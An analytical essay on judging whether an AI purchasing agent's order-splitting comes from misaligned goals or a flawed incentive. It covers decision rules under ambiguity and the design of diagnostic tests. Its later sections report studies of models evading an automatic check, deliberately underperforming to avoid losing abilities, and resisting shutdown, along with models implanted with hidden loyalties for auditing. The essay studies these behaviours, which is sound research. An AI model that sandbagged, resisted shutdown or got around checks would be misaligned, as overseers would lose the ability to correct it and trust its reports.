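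In Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the bank's independent directors blame the sales targets and the pressure to meet them for the misconduct. Managers called their plans "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. When the bank found misconduct, it generally dismissed the employee, about a thousand times a year, without asking what had led to it. The directors write that "effect was confused with cause". In the terms of the loss table, the bank replaced the agent without changing the incentive.

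The evidence for an incentive flaw is fairly good. The directors' consultants measured the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit, since an unfunded account may be one that the customer didn't want. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and rose above 95% by 2016. The recovery proves little by itself, because the bank eased its targets and tightened its supervision at about the same time. A sales campaign called Jump into January, which raised the daily targets for one month, provides better evidence. In every year from 2008, the share was lower in January than in the average month, and the higher targets probably explain this better than a yearly change in employees' honesty.

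The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), reached a similar view. In its 2020 charges against former executives, it alleged that the business model was the root cause and that the problem had lasted at least 14 years. According to the OCC's summary, its January 2025 decisions, which followed a 38-day hearing, describe thousands of employees who engaged in misconduct under pressure to meet unreasonable goals.

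The employees were still partly to blame. Colleagues under the same targets refused to open false accounts, and the directors credit some senior managers with challenging the goals. The bank had reason both to dismiss people who deceived customers and to drop the targets, but for years it only dismissed people.

### Keeping costs out of the probability

Raising the reported probability to be safe counts the harm of missed misalignment twice, because the firm's loss table already includes it. Suppose an investigator considers missed misalignment ten times as bad as a false alarm and so multiplies the odds by ten. The 1.8% from baseline B becomes about 16%, and the 8.4% becomes about 48%. If the true posterior is 1.8%, the firm would then do both, at a loss of 70, when repairing the score has an expected loss of 28.

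A probability that already includes one division's costs is also useless to a division with different costs. Another division may run the same agent without the power to spend money, and that division needs the unadjusted 8.4% to apply its own cost table.

There is some evidence from machine learning that mixing the two can also damage the estimates. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied programs that classify images. One task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a missed case counting 99 times as much as a false alarm. Engineers often build such a weight into the training to penalise missed cases more heavily. Autor and colleagues compared this with training the program without the weight and adjusting its predictions afterwards. They applied the weight when scoring both methods, which should have favoured weighted training. For pneumonia, adjusting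 the predictions afterwards did better in every run and at every stage of training, and they report the same overall result for a standard set of everyday images.

Their explanation is that training rewards a program both for learning to tell cases apart and for choosing an answer for each. The weight rewards the right choices but weakens the reward for learning. Under a common training penalty, a 99-to-1 weight makes it best to report 92% for a patient whose real risk is 10%, and 99% for one whose real risk is 50%. When nearly every doubtful case gets an answer close to certainty, learning which of the two patients is in more danger does little to reduce the penalty.

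Autor and colleagues studied two tasks and do not claim that weighting always fails. Their learners were programs, and a committee of investigators learns differently. Still, a similar effect is easy to imagine in an office where everyone knows that clearing a dangerous agent ends careers. Investigators who will recommend replacement either way have little reason to find out whether review delays explain the splits.

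### Who pays, and which explanation suits them

The loss table adds up losses that fall on different people, each of whom has their own threshold for action. Suppose the firm would bear only 400 of the 1,000 that a misaligned agent costs, and its suppliers and customers would bear the rest. The firm's own threshold for replacing the agent is then 60/400, or 15%. At an 8.4% probability of misalignment, the firm keeps the agent, although replacing it would be cheaper overall.

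People seldom argue openly that a remedy would be too burdensome for them personally. It is easier to argue that the explanation that would justify it is unlikely.

Developers sell the same model to many customers, so a finding of goal misalignment could cost them far more than one contract. If the customer's scoring rule is to blame, the customer pays for the repair. This gives developers a reason to blame flawed incentives rather than misaligned goals, although that explanation is also embarrassing if the incentives came from their own training. Some developers may gain from an alarming story, since it makes their model look powerful and their testing thorough.

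*If we had a misalignment warning shot* expects companies in a race with their competitors, and people who doubt the danger, to resist any expensive response. It argues that a company may still act out of self-interest, because a model that sabotages research slows the company down. It also notes that there are many options short of withdrawing a model, such as monitoring it more closely, even though that makes it less useful. Each option needs its own threshold, because the smaller a precaution's burden relative to the harm it prevents, the lower the probability needed to justify it. A developer who discusses only withdrawal makes every response look excessive.

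Inside the firm that uses the agent, the manager who designed the score would rather blame the agent, and the manager who chose the agent would rather blame the score. If admitting a bad score would do the first manager reputational harm equivalent to 50, that manager will never want to repair a flaw worth 40, however obvious it is. The Wells Fargo directors found that senior managers had considered it "convenient" to blame individual wrongdoers instead of the sales model. The Financial Brand, a trade publication, quotes the OCC's harsher judgement that the bank tolerated the misconduct as an acceptable side effect of a profitable model.

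The directors had interests too. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complains that their report largely ignores the board's central role. The report lists three ways the board could have done better, but it criticizes the managers much more severely. The directors' interest in the conclusions is a reason to look for independent support. The OCC's charges provide some for the claim about the sales model, but they do not settle how much blame the board deserves.

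The Post Office combined more roles than any of these. It investigated the shortfalls, brought the prosecutions in England and Wales, and claimed the missing money for itself. Each conviction would have made it more expensive to admit that the data were unreliable. Taxpayers, who had no part in the decisions, eventually paid much of the bill. In May 2026, Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported that they had paid £86 million to a single law firm for representing the Post Office.

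Critics of AI companies don't pay for the replacement or the repair, and they lose little by being wrong. Those who have long warned about misaligned AI gain standing from a confirmed case, while those who have called such warnings hype gain from a harmless explanation. Researchers who investigate AI behaviour have a milder interest, since both alarming incidents and doubts about their causes create demand for their work.

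Knowles and colleagues add that organisations tend to concentrate on the tangible cost of trusting someone who doesn't deserve it, and to neglect the less tangible cost of distrusting someone who does. They are writing about people judged by automated systems, such as loan applicants. With a profitable AI agent, the firm may well neglect the cost of misplaced trust instead, because it sees the agent's savings every month but sees the harm from misalignment only if it occurs.

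The firm can limit these pressures by having one person estimate the probability and others supply the costs, in writing and under their own names. The estimate should come from someone who neither designed the score nor chose the agent. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams makes a related argument that compensation should be taken away from the body that caused the harm, because the public will never believe that a scheme run by the alleged wrongdoer is truly independent.

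## Choosing when the probabilities themselves are in doubt

Suppose the firm can afford only one remedy. Based on its loss table, the expected loss in thousands of dollars is $10 + 1{,}000p$ for repairing the incentive and $100 - 40p$ for replacing the agent. Replacement has the lower expected loss once $p$ exceeds 90/1,040, or 8.65%. The averaged posterior is 8.36%, so repair is slightly better, with an expected loss of 93.6 against 96.7.

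This result is hard to defend with much confidence. If baseline B had a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.20, the posterior would be 8.76% and the firm would replace the agent.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, ask how such deep uncertainties should influence a prudent decision. In the firm's case, risk is the chance variation that makes an agent with a 12% rate split 14 orders in one batch and 10 in the next. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how much weight each baseline deserves, and misspecification is the possibility that neither baseline is right. Expected loss handles risk well, but people who doubt that it handles ambiguity and misspecification have proposed several alternatives.

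### What averaging hides

This calculation assumes that which baseline is right is independent of the agent's goals. After 14 splits, there is a 92% probability that B is right and an 8% probability that A is right. The posterior probability of misalignment is 1.8% under B and 84% under A, so the weighted average is 8.36%. If both baselines had given 8.36%, the expected losses would be the same, but the firm would be in a much more comfortable position because the probability wouldn't depend on which baseline was right.

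Admitting that the weights are uncertain does not help. If the firm thinks B's weight is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30, the average is 0.20 and the posterior is still 8.36%.

Defenders of averaging can reply that disagreement between the baselines does not change the firm's expected loss. Over many decisions, a firm whose probabilities were right on average could not do better with another rule. Close to the threshold, the choice also hardly matters, since the expected losses from the two remedies differ by only $3,000.

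But the reply depends on the probabilities being right on average. Errors in the two directions also have different costs. If B deserved a weight of 0.10, the posterior would be 15% and repair would cost 68 more than replacement in expectation. If B deserved 0.30, the posterior would be 5.8% and replacement would cost 30 more than repair.

### Minimax regret

The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action in the same circumstances. Repairing the incentive risks a regret of 950 from missed misalignment, while replacing the agent risks a regret of 90 from a false alarm. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose worst regret is smallest, so the firm replaces the agent.

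Neither figure includes a probability, so the answer would be the same after 8 splits or 40. This appeals to someone who has no idea how likely misalignment is, but it makes no use of what the firm has learned from the order log.

The answer also depends heavily on which cases the firm lists. Suppose it adds the possibility that the new agent is misaligned too. Replacement could then cost 1,100 where repair would have cost 10, a regret of 1,090. This exceeds 950, so the firm now keeps its agent. It would do so even if the chance of a misaligned successor were one in a million, which would add only $1 to the expected loss of replacement.

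Adding an action that nobody would take can have the same effect. Suppose the firm could also put the agent in charge of all its contracts, which would earn $900,000 if the agent is an incentive follower and lose $20 million if it is misaligned. The firm would reject this option under every rule considered here. But adding it raises the regret of replacing an incentive follower from $90,000 to $1 million, while the worst regret of repair stays at $950,000, so the firm switches from replacement to repair. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that such violations of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives" are very widespread under minimax regret.

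The same paper reports, however, that the economist Jörg Stoye derived the rule from eight axioms, and notes that people may knowingly give up some expected return to avoid regret. Savage's axioms lead to expected utility instead, so the dispute is partly about which axioms a reasonable person should accept.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) proposes a compromise in which the decision-maker considers several probability distributions and weights the regret calculated under each. Suppose the firm gives baseline B a weight of 1 and baseline A a weight of 0.086, the ratio of 8% to 92%. The worst weighted regret is then 69 for repair and 88 for replacement, so the firm repairs the incentive. A cautious rule can therefore favour repair if it takes the evidence against baseline A into account.

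### The worst case over a set of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because black and red would each need to have less than an even chance in the second urn.

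Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such people consider a whole set of probabilities, judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set, and choose the bet for which this value is highest. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive it from axioms, including "uncertainty aversion", which requires that a mixture of two equally attractive bets be at least as good as either.

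If the firm's set contains the posteriors from baselines A and B, the worst expected loss is 853 for repair and 99 for replacement, so the firm replaces the agent. But the 853 comes from baseline A, which the 14 splits have largely discredited. Because the firm treats A and B as separate possibilities and uses whichever gives the higher expected loss, evidence against A never reduces A's influence.

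A more sensible set gives both baselines some weight in every belief. If B's weight ranges from 0.10 to 0.30, the posteriors range from 5.8% to 15%. The worst expected loss is then 162 for repair and 98 for replacement, so the firm still replaces the agent.

A firm that uses maxmin can also break its own plans. Suppose it considers only two beliefs, that baseline A is certainly right or that baseline B is, and decides before the count how many splits would justify replacing the agent. Incentive followers split more orders under B, so B always produces more needless replacements and is the worst case for any such plan. The best plan under B is to replace the agent at 17 splits or more. If the firm then counts 14 splits, A becomes the worst case for repair, and the firm wants to replace the agent even though its plan ruled that out. Economists have found sets of beliefs that avoid this conflict,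 but only when the order in which information arrives is fixed.

Maxmin depends on the list too, though less than minimax regret does. In the version with posteriors from 5.8% to 15%, a one-in-a-million chance of a misaligned successor makes no difference. But if one manager puts that chance at 10% and the firm adds this belief to the set, the worst expected loss of replacement rises to 198 and the firm repairs the incentive. *Playing it Safe* (2023) makes the general point that adding beliefs under which the safe action is especially bad can make a more cautious person choose a riskier action than a less cautious person would.

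Every method depends on the list, as an advocate of maxmin can point out. But an improbable addition can determine the worst case, which is what maxmin uses, while barely changing an average.

### Degrees of caution

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) separates how much ambiguity there is from how much the decision-maker dislikes it. Maxmin combines the two, because a larger set of beliefs could reflect either less information or more caution.

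In their rule, the firm calculates the expected loss $L_k$ of an action under each baseline $k$, then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_k \mu_k\, \varphi(-L_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the probability that baseline $k$ is right and $\varphi$ is an increasing function. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule is the same as minimising expected loss. If $\varphi$ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, a bad expected loss under one baseline counts for more than an equally large improvement under another. Maxmin is the limiting case of infinite aversion to ambiguity.

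Repair has an expected loss of 28 if B is right and 853 if A is right, while replacement has an expected loss of 99 or 66, respectively. Because the expected loss of repair depends much more on which baseline is right, a little aversion to ambiguity is enough for the firm to prefer replacement. One measure of this aversion is how much the firm would pay to remove doubt about whether its expected loss is zero or $100,000, when it considers both equally likely. Under a common form of $\varphi$, the firm should replace the agent if it would pay even $150 more than the average of $50,000.

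The main objection is that the rule still needs the probabilities $\mu_k$, which the firm doubts. It is also odd to treat an 8% chance that A is right differently from an 8% chance in a lottery. Klibanoff and colleagues reply by imagining a manager whose experts report different probabilities. The manager may put the chance that a particular expert is the best informed at 20% as a best guess, but that guess rests on less information than a known 20% chance in a lottery, so the manager may want to act on it more cautiously.

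### When no baseline may be right

The rules so far use only probabilities from the firm's own baselines. If suppliers ship small orders first, more data can make the firm confident in a false explanation, and a cautious choice between A and B will not help much.

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, let the decision-maker consider probabilities outside the models on the list, but count them for less the further they are from those models. They describe these extra probabilities as a "protective belt". In the simplest version, the firm starts from one probability of misalignment $q$, here 8.36%, and judges each action by

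$$\max_p \left\{ L(p) - \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, q) \right\},$$

where $L(p)$ is the action's expected loss at probability $p$ and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is as if an opponent could change the probability to make the action look worse, but had to pay for the change. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the cheaper the change and the more the firm fears that its model is wrong.

With $\lambda$ at 1,000, the opponent raises the probability of misalignment to 20% when the firm considers repair, which gives repair a value of 144 after subtracting the penalty. Replacement has a value of 97, because its loss hardly depends on the probability. The firm would choose repair only if $\lambda$ were above about 13,000, where it would have almost no fear of misspecification.

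If the firm starts from several models, it uses the worst result among them. With an infinite $\lambda$, this becomes maxmin over those models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore regard ordinary maxmin as the rule of someone who is cautious about which of the models is right but not worried that they may all be wrong.

Nobody at the firm knows what $\lambda$ should be. If it is very small, the opponent can make misalignment certain with almost no penalty, and the firm compares 1,010 with 100 whatever the evidence. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that allowing too many kinds of misspecification may leave little of value to say about the decision. For the analysis to be useful, the firm has to limit the misspecification it considers, and that limit is a judgement, as the baseline weights were.

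Sometimes this fear should not change the decision at all. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) considers a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial conducted only in Pennsylvania. More patients from Pennsylvania would not show whether the rest of the country responds in the same way. Adusumilli nevertheless finds, in a large-sample analysis, that the regulator should decide as if the model were correct, however wrong it may be, because both the possible misspecification and the losses are symmetric around what the regulator wants to know.

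The firm's regret is 950 for missing misalignment and 90 for a false alarm, so the opponent gains much more by raising the probability of misalignment than by lowering it. If both regrets were 90, a firm using the formula above would repair the incentive at every value of $\lambda$, because the opponent could exaggerate both mistakes equally and an incentive follower would remain the more likely explanation.

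### A fixed false-alarm rate

The firm could avoid using priors and losses by setting a limit on how often it wrongly blames an incentive follower's goals, say 5% of the time. If it trusts baseline A, it should then raise the alarm at 10 or more splits in 100, which an incentive follower would reach about 3% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 9 would increase the false-alarm rate to just over 6%.

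Raising the alarm at 10 splits protects an incentive follower only if baseline A is right. Under baseline B, an incentive follower would reach 10 splits about 77% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5% under both baselines, the firm has to wait for 19 splits, and it would then have about a 36% chance of missing an agent that splits 20% of its orders. The 14 splits in the log are enough to raise the alarm if the firm relies on A alone, but not if it guards against false alarms under both baselines.

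Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since at least 1973. Gilboa and Schmeidler cite work by Huber and Strassen from that year on testing one set of probability distributions against another.

A fixed rate is easy to explain and audit, and it gives an agent's developer a guarantee that does not depend on the firm's suspicions. But the 5% is unrelated to the losses that the mistakes cause. In the one-repair example, the firm minimises its expected loss by replacing the agent at 15 or more splits. An agent that splits 20% of its orders then escapes replacement only 8% of the time, and the false-alarm rate, averaged over the baselines with their original weights, is about 4%. Before the count, this plan has an expected loss of 20, compared with 28 if the alarm threshold is 10 splits and 30 if it is 19.

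A defender of a fixed rate can reply that the comparison uses the prior and weights the firm was trying to avoid. Still, the firm should at least calculate the rate of missed misalignment before accepting the guarantee. If it finds 36% unacceptable, it already has a view about how much missed misalignment matters relative to false alarms.

### How much discretion to give the agent

All these rules are for deciding whether to keep or remove the agent. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) instead ask how much discretion to give an AI that might be misaligned. In their model, a hospital decides which patient attributes to show an AI, which then reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. The AI's goal is either to help the hospital or to harm it. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats needlessly.

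The hospital can check the AI's report against existing data, but this gives limited protection. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and an attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, with the smaller group containing exactly those who need it. In the best case, the AI reports this. In the worst case, it reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This false report matches the known total of 40%, so the hospital treats the larger group, none of whom need it.

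To limit the damage, the hospital can show the AI only attributes that single out rare groups. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the rest, the AI can cause needless treatment for at most 1%. It can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 99%, because the hospital already knows that most of them don't need it. The drawback is that a helpful AI can also identify at most 1% of patients.

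Fudenberg and Liang give the worst case a weight $\alpha$, which can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. If the share of patients who need treatment is below one-third or above two-thirds in every group, the hospital should show the AI everything useful when $\alpha$ is below 1/2 and nothing when it is above 1/2. Partial access is never strictly better, because each additional patient the AI can influence adds as much to the possible harm as to the possible benefit.

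Partial access can be best when closer to half of patients need treatment, because the AI then has more ways to mislead. If 40% of patients need treatment, full access is best when $\alpha$ is below 1/3. The hospital should limit the AI's influence to about 20% of patients when $\alpha$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and give it no access when $\alpha$ is above 1/2.

At 8.36%, the firm would be well inside the region of full trust, but it should not use these thresholds. Fudenberg and Liang assume that a correct treatment gains as much as a needless one loses, while the firm's two regrets differ by a factor of more than ten. They also assume a single decision and an AI that is either perfectly helpful or determined to do harm. A reckless purchasing agent is somewhere between those two types, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to future work.

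The firm can still compare how quickly harm and benefit grow with access. Suppose it repairs the incentive and lets the agent handle only a tenth of its spending, which reduces the loss from misalignment from 1,000 to 100. At an 8.36% probability of misalignment, this restriction is better than either remedy alone if it costs less than about 75 in lost savings. If it costs less than 40, its worst regret is also lower than that of replacement.

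### When the choice of rule matters

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set. The firm should look for such a choice before arguing about which decision rule to use. If misalignment would cost $10 million, replacement qualifies, because the threshold falls to 0.9%, which is below even baseline B's posterior.

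If a misaligned agent would cost only $200,000, the threshold for replacement would be 37.5%, and repair would be cheaper at every posterior probability between 5.8% and 15%. Minimax regret would still favour replacement, because its maximum regret would be $90,000, compared with $150,000 for repair. This is a good reason not to use minimax regret when the firm can defend a range of probabilities. The other rules for ambiguity matter mainly when the threshold falls inside that range, as 8.65% does.

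In the original example, with enough money for both remedies, the choice of rule does not matter either:

| Rule (values in thousands of dollars, lower is better) | Repair only | Replace only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 93.6 | 96.7 | **70** |
| Minimax regret | 950 | 90 | **60** |
| Minimax weighted regret | 69 | 88 | **59** |
| Maxmin over baselines A and B | 853 | 99 | **70** |
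| Misspecification, with $\lambda$ at 1,000 | 144 | 97 | **70** |

Doing both costs 70 whichever explanation is right, so aversion to ambiguity only makes it more attractive. It is not objectively rational, because repair alone would cost only 28 if the firm were sure of baseline B. But every rule in the table favours doing both, so people who disagree about which rule to use can still agree on what to do. A firm that thinks it can afford only one remedy should therefore check whether its budget can be increased. In expectation, doing both would be worth up to $23,600 in extra costs, such as interest.

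If the budget really is fixed, the firm should first complete its list of cases, because even a 5% chance of a misaligned successor would far outweigh the difference of 3 between the remedies. If the successor is known to be sound, a firm with serious doubts about its baseline weights has good reason to replace the agent, since it gives up only 3 to avoid a possible loss of 1,010. The firm should write down the rule, along with the prior and the baseline weights, before anyone counts the splits.

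## Testing the explanations before acting

The firm's only evidence so far is the 14 splits. It can get more by changing the agent's situation and watching whether the splitting continues. But a test costs money, and a misaligned agent can do harm while the firm waits for the result.

### What certainty would be worth

At a posterior of 8.4%, a firm that can afford both remedies should use both, at a loss of 70 (in thousands of dollars, as before). If it knew for certain which explanation was right, it would only repair the incentive for an incentive follower, at a loss of 10, and only replace a misaligned agent, at a loss of 60. Its expected loss would be

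$$0.916 \times 10 + 0.084 \times 60 \approx 14.$$

Certainty is therefore worth about 56, or $56,000. No test can be worth more than that, so the firm can turn down a more expensive investigation without studying its design.

### A test that can be wrong

Suppose the firm removes the delivery penalty for reviewed orders and watches the next batch. It estimates a 0.9 probability that splitting will fall if incentives are the cause, and a 0.2 probability if the agent's goals are the cause.

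The first number is below 1 because an incentive follower might not notice the change. It might also never have counted review time, as baseline A assumes, but A has only about 1% of the weight after the 14 splits. The second number is above 0 because a misaligned agent might suspect a test, or might not want to escape review enough to split orders once the score stops rewarding it.

| Result | Probability | Posterior for misalignment | Cheapest action | Expected loss |
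|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting falls | 84% | 2% | Repair the incentive only | 30 |
| Splitting does not fall | 16% | 42% | Do both | 70 |

The average expected loss is about 36, so the test is worth about 34. All of this value comes from the first row, because if splitting doesn't fall, the firm does what it would have done anyway.

The firm has to subtract the cost of the test and the harm done while waiting from the test's value. If the losses from an unrepaired flaw and a misaligned agent build up evenly over two years, each month of waiting adds about 5 to the expected loss. A one-month test that takes 5 in staff time then has a net value of about 24. The monthly average understates the danger if the agent could do most of its damage in the first week.

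The test's value depends heavily on the 0.2, the least certain number. If the chance that a misaligned agent would stop splitting were 60%, the test would be worth only about 2. Above 63%, it would be worth nothing, because even a good result would leave the posterior probability of misalignment above the 6% threshold for replacing the agent.

Higher stakes can also make a test worthless. If a misaligned agent would cost $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.6%, and the firm should do both even after a good result. For a good result to change that decision, a misaligned agent would have to pass the test less than 6% of the time.

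Researchers can estimate how often a test misses misalignment by trying it on models with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for this purpose. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. Implanted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so the resulting miss rate is only a rough guide.

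A test can also incriminate a model that made an innocent mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes comparing two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake. In a version the researchers tried, both models send money to an address that differs from a friend's by one letter. One model has instructions to divert the money. The other is trying to repay the friend, but the researchers have changed the address everywhere it appears in that model's context. If an investigation incriminates both models, its result shows only that the payment happened and is not evidence about the motive.

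### Changing the incentive, the agent, or both

Removing the delivery penalty changes the agent's incentive without changing the agent itself. If splitting then falls, the penalty was probably contributing to it, though the agent may still have a weaker wish to escape review.

The firm could instead keep the same score and give the same orders to a model from another developer. If that model also splits about 14% of them, the firm doesn't need to blame the current agent's goals. If it splits far fewer, something about the current agent contributes to the splitting, though this could be its ability or its training. When Aditya and Gerson asked several models to improve an email to investors, Kimi K2.5 often disclosed a damaging fact about the company and DeepSeek v3.2 never did. The email alone therefore can't explain the disclosures, but the comparison doesn't show which of Kimi's traits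 led to them.

Crossing the two changes gives more information than making either one alone. Exam researchers use a similar idea when some candidates may have seen some of the questions in advance. Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, model the log-odds that candidate $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$\theta_i - \beta_j + \xi_i \eta_j \delta,$$

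where $\theta_i$ is the candidate's ability and $\beta_j$ the question's difficulty. The variable $\xi_i$ is 1 for a candidate who has seen the leaked questions and 0 for anyone else, while $\eta_j$ is 1 for a leaked question and 0 for any other. The advantage $\delta$ appears only when both are 1. A cheat does no better than expected on a fresh question, and an honest candidate does no better than expected on a leaked one. The model treats response times in the same way, since people answer questions they have already seen faster.

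The firm can run the present agent and another one under both the old score and a new score that ignores review time. Three results would be fairly easy to recognise:

| Share of large orders split | Present agent, old score | Present agent, new score | Other agent, old score | Other agent, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone matters | 14% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| The agent alone matters | 14% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
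| Only the combination matters | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last row has the same pattern as the exam but is harder to interpret. When a candidate does unusually well only on leaked questions, prior knowledge is a natural explanation. An agent that splits orders only under the old score might have learned in training to count the days until delivery, which would make it the kind of incentive follower that baseline B describes. Or it might be unusually willing to get around a control when doing so raises its score. The firm would need another test to distinguish these explanations, such as the one with slow credit checks.

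The crossed design also needs a lot of data. With 100 orders in each cell, the estimate of the combined effect has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the firm could easily miss an effect of 9 points.

The joint hypothesis problem also remains. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that their method requires a correct baseline, because it attributes every deviation from it to prior knowledge of the questions. They suggest checking the baseline on earlier exams with no leaks. The firm's nearest equivalent is the record of its human buyers.

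### Editing what the agent sees

The firm can rerun a single order in a copy of its ordering system and change one item in the material the agent reads, much as Anthropic did after its security incidents. For example, it could delete a message about a backlog in the review department. If the agent's record is long, the firm can first restart the agent from different points in the record to find where the decision to split arises, then edit only the material around that point.

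In Aditya and Gerson's email study, a company was seeking investment, and an internal legal review had found that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, so the material clearly triggered the warnings. But the model could have had any of several motives, including ethical concern, fear of breaking the law and a wish to protect the investors.

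Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single edit. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several motives together. Some motives had no visible effect until others were gone. For example, moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden changed nothing at first but had an effect once several stronger motives had been removed. An investigator who tests one factor at a time and drops those without an effect can therefore discard a real cause.

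The researchers also varied who received the email. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 11% of those to landlords. The rates for a reporter and a regulator were 29% and 23%, although either could have acted on an ethical complaint. This suggests the recipient's financial exposure mattered. The model's own explanations would not have shown this clearly, because it cited many motives at once and the most frequently cited motive did not have the largest effect.

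This gives the firm a reason to vary who carries out the review as well as how long it takes. If the agent splits orders to avoid a human reviewer but not an equally slow automatic one, delay can't be the whole explanation.

### Changing one thing by degrees

*Model Incrimination* describes a two-step protocol in which investigators read a model's written reasoning for possible motives and then test them by changing the environment. A change made by degrees is harder to explain away than a single edit. Researchers used one to study why Kimi K2 Thinking got around an automatic check in 13% of runs instead of fixing the errors that blocked its work. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work and claims that the shortcut was more proper than what the user had asked for.

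The shortcut became steadily less common as the number of errors fell, which suggests that the work involved was the real reason for it. A single edit might reduce the shortcut by accident, for instance because the new wording sounds stricter, but an accident is less likely to produce a steady decline over several levels. The firm can run the same kind of test by setting the review time to five days, then three, then one. An incentive follower should split fewer orders at each step, while an agent that wants to escape review has no reason to change until the disadvantages of splitting outweigh the benefits.

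Kimi never tried to hide its shortcut, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't know its developer would disapprove. A model may knowingly take a forbidden shortcut and still be unwilling to cover it up.

### Clarifying the instruction

Clarifying the instruction takes little effort and can have a very large effect. In an experiment described in a companion post on designing such experiments, Gerson and Aditya told DeepSeek R1 that they were evaluating it for deployment. According to a file in its environment, a model that scored above 50% on some arithmetic questions would not be deployed and would have abilities removed. R1 could answer nearly all the questions, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

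R1 deliberately underperformed, apparently because it thought the researchers wanted a low score, though the behavior looks like self-preservation. Its reasoning kept returning to a sentence in which the researchers said they wanted to find out whether it could be deployed. They removed the sentence, lengthened the file, and moved the consequences into a list of past changes with a note that models would not see them. Deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to zero in OpenAI's o3.

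Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about what the user wanted fully explains the behaviour. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the edits also made the consequences less prominent. A model that cared somewhat about being deployed might attend less to a threat listed among old changes. To separate the two explanations, one could leave the threat where it was and add a plain sentence asking for the highest possible score.

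### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best-known disagreement about such a test began with an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. Models solved a series of maths problems and used a command to request each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next request would shut down their machine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Palisade tested thirteen models, and that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

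Those models had been given a task but no instruction to accept a shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow it, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5 but stayed at 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interrupted the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda built a similar environment in 2025 and reported the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

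| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace the wiped one | 100% |
| Ordinary instruction, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except an immediate call for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to save its answers, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. With their clarified instruction, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs each. A one-week replication published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, used Palisade's code with o4-mini. Resistance fell from about 15% to zero with the clarified wording, in 100 runs per condition. Zero in 100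 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. The last row of the table is probably its best evidence. A model that valued its own survival would have a reason to resist shutdown both before and after finishing the task, and the researchers hadn't strengthened the instruction in that condition. The clarified instruction is weaker evidence, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey an emphatic enough order. The researchers say that their results don't rule out such a preference, and that this environment alone shouldn't change anyone's mind much about self-preservation.

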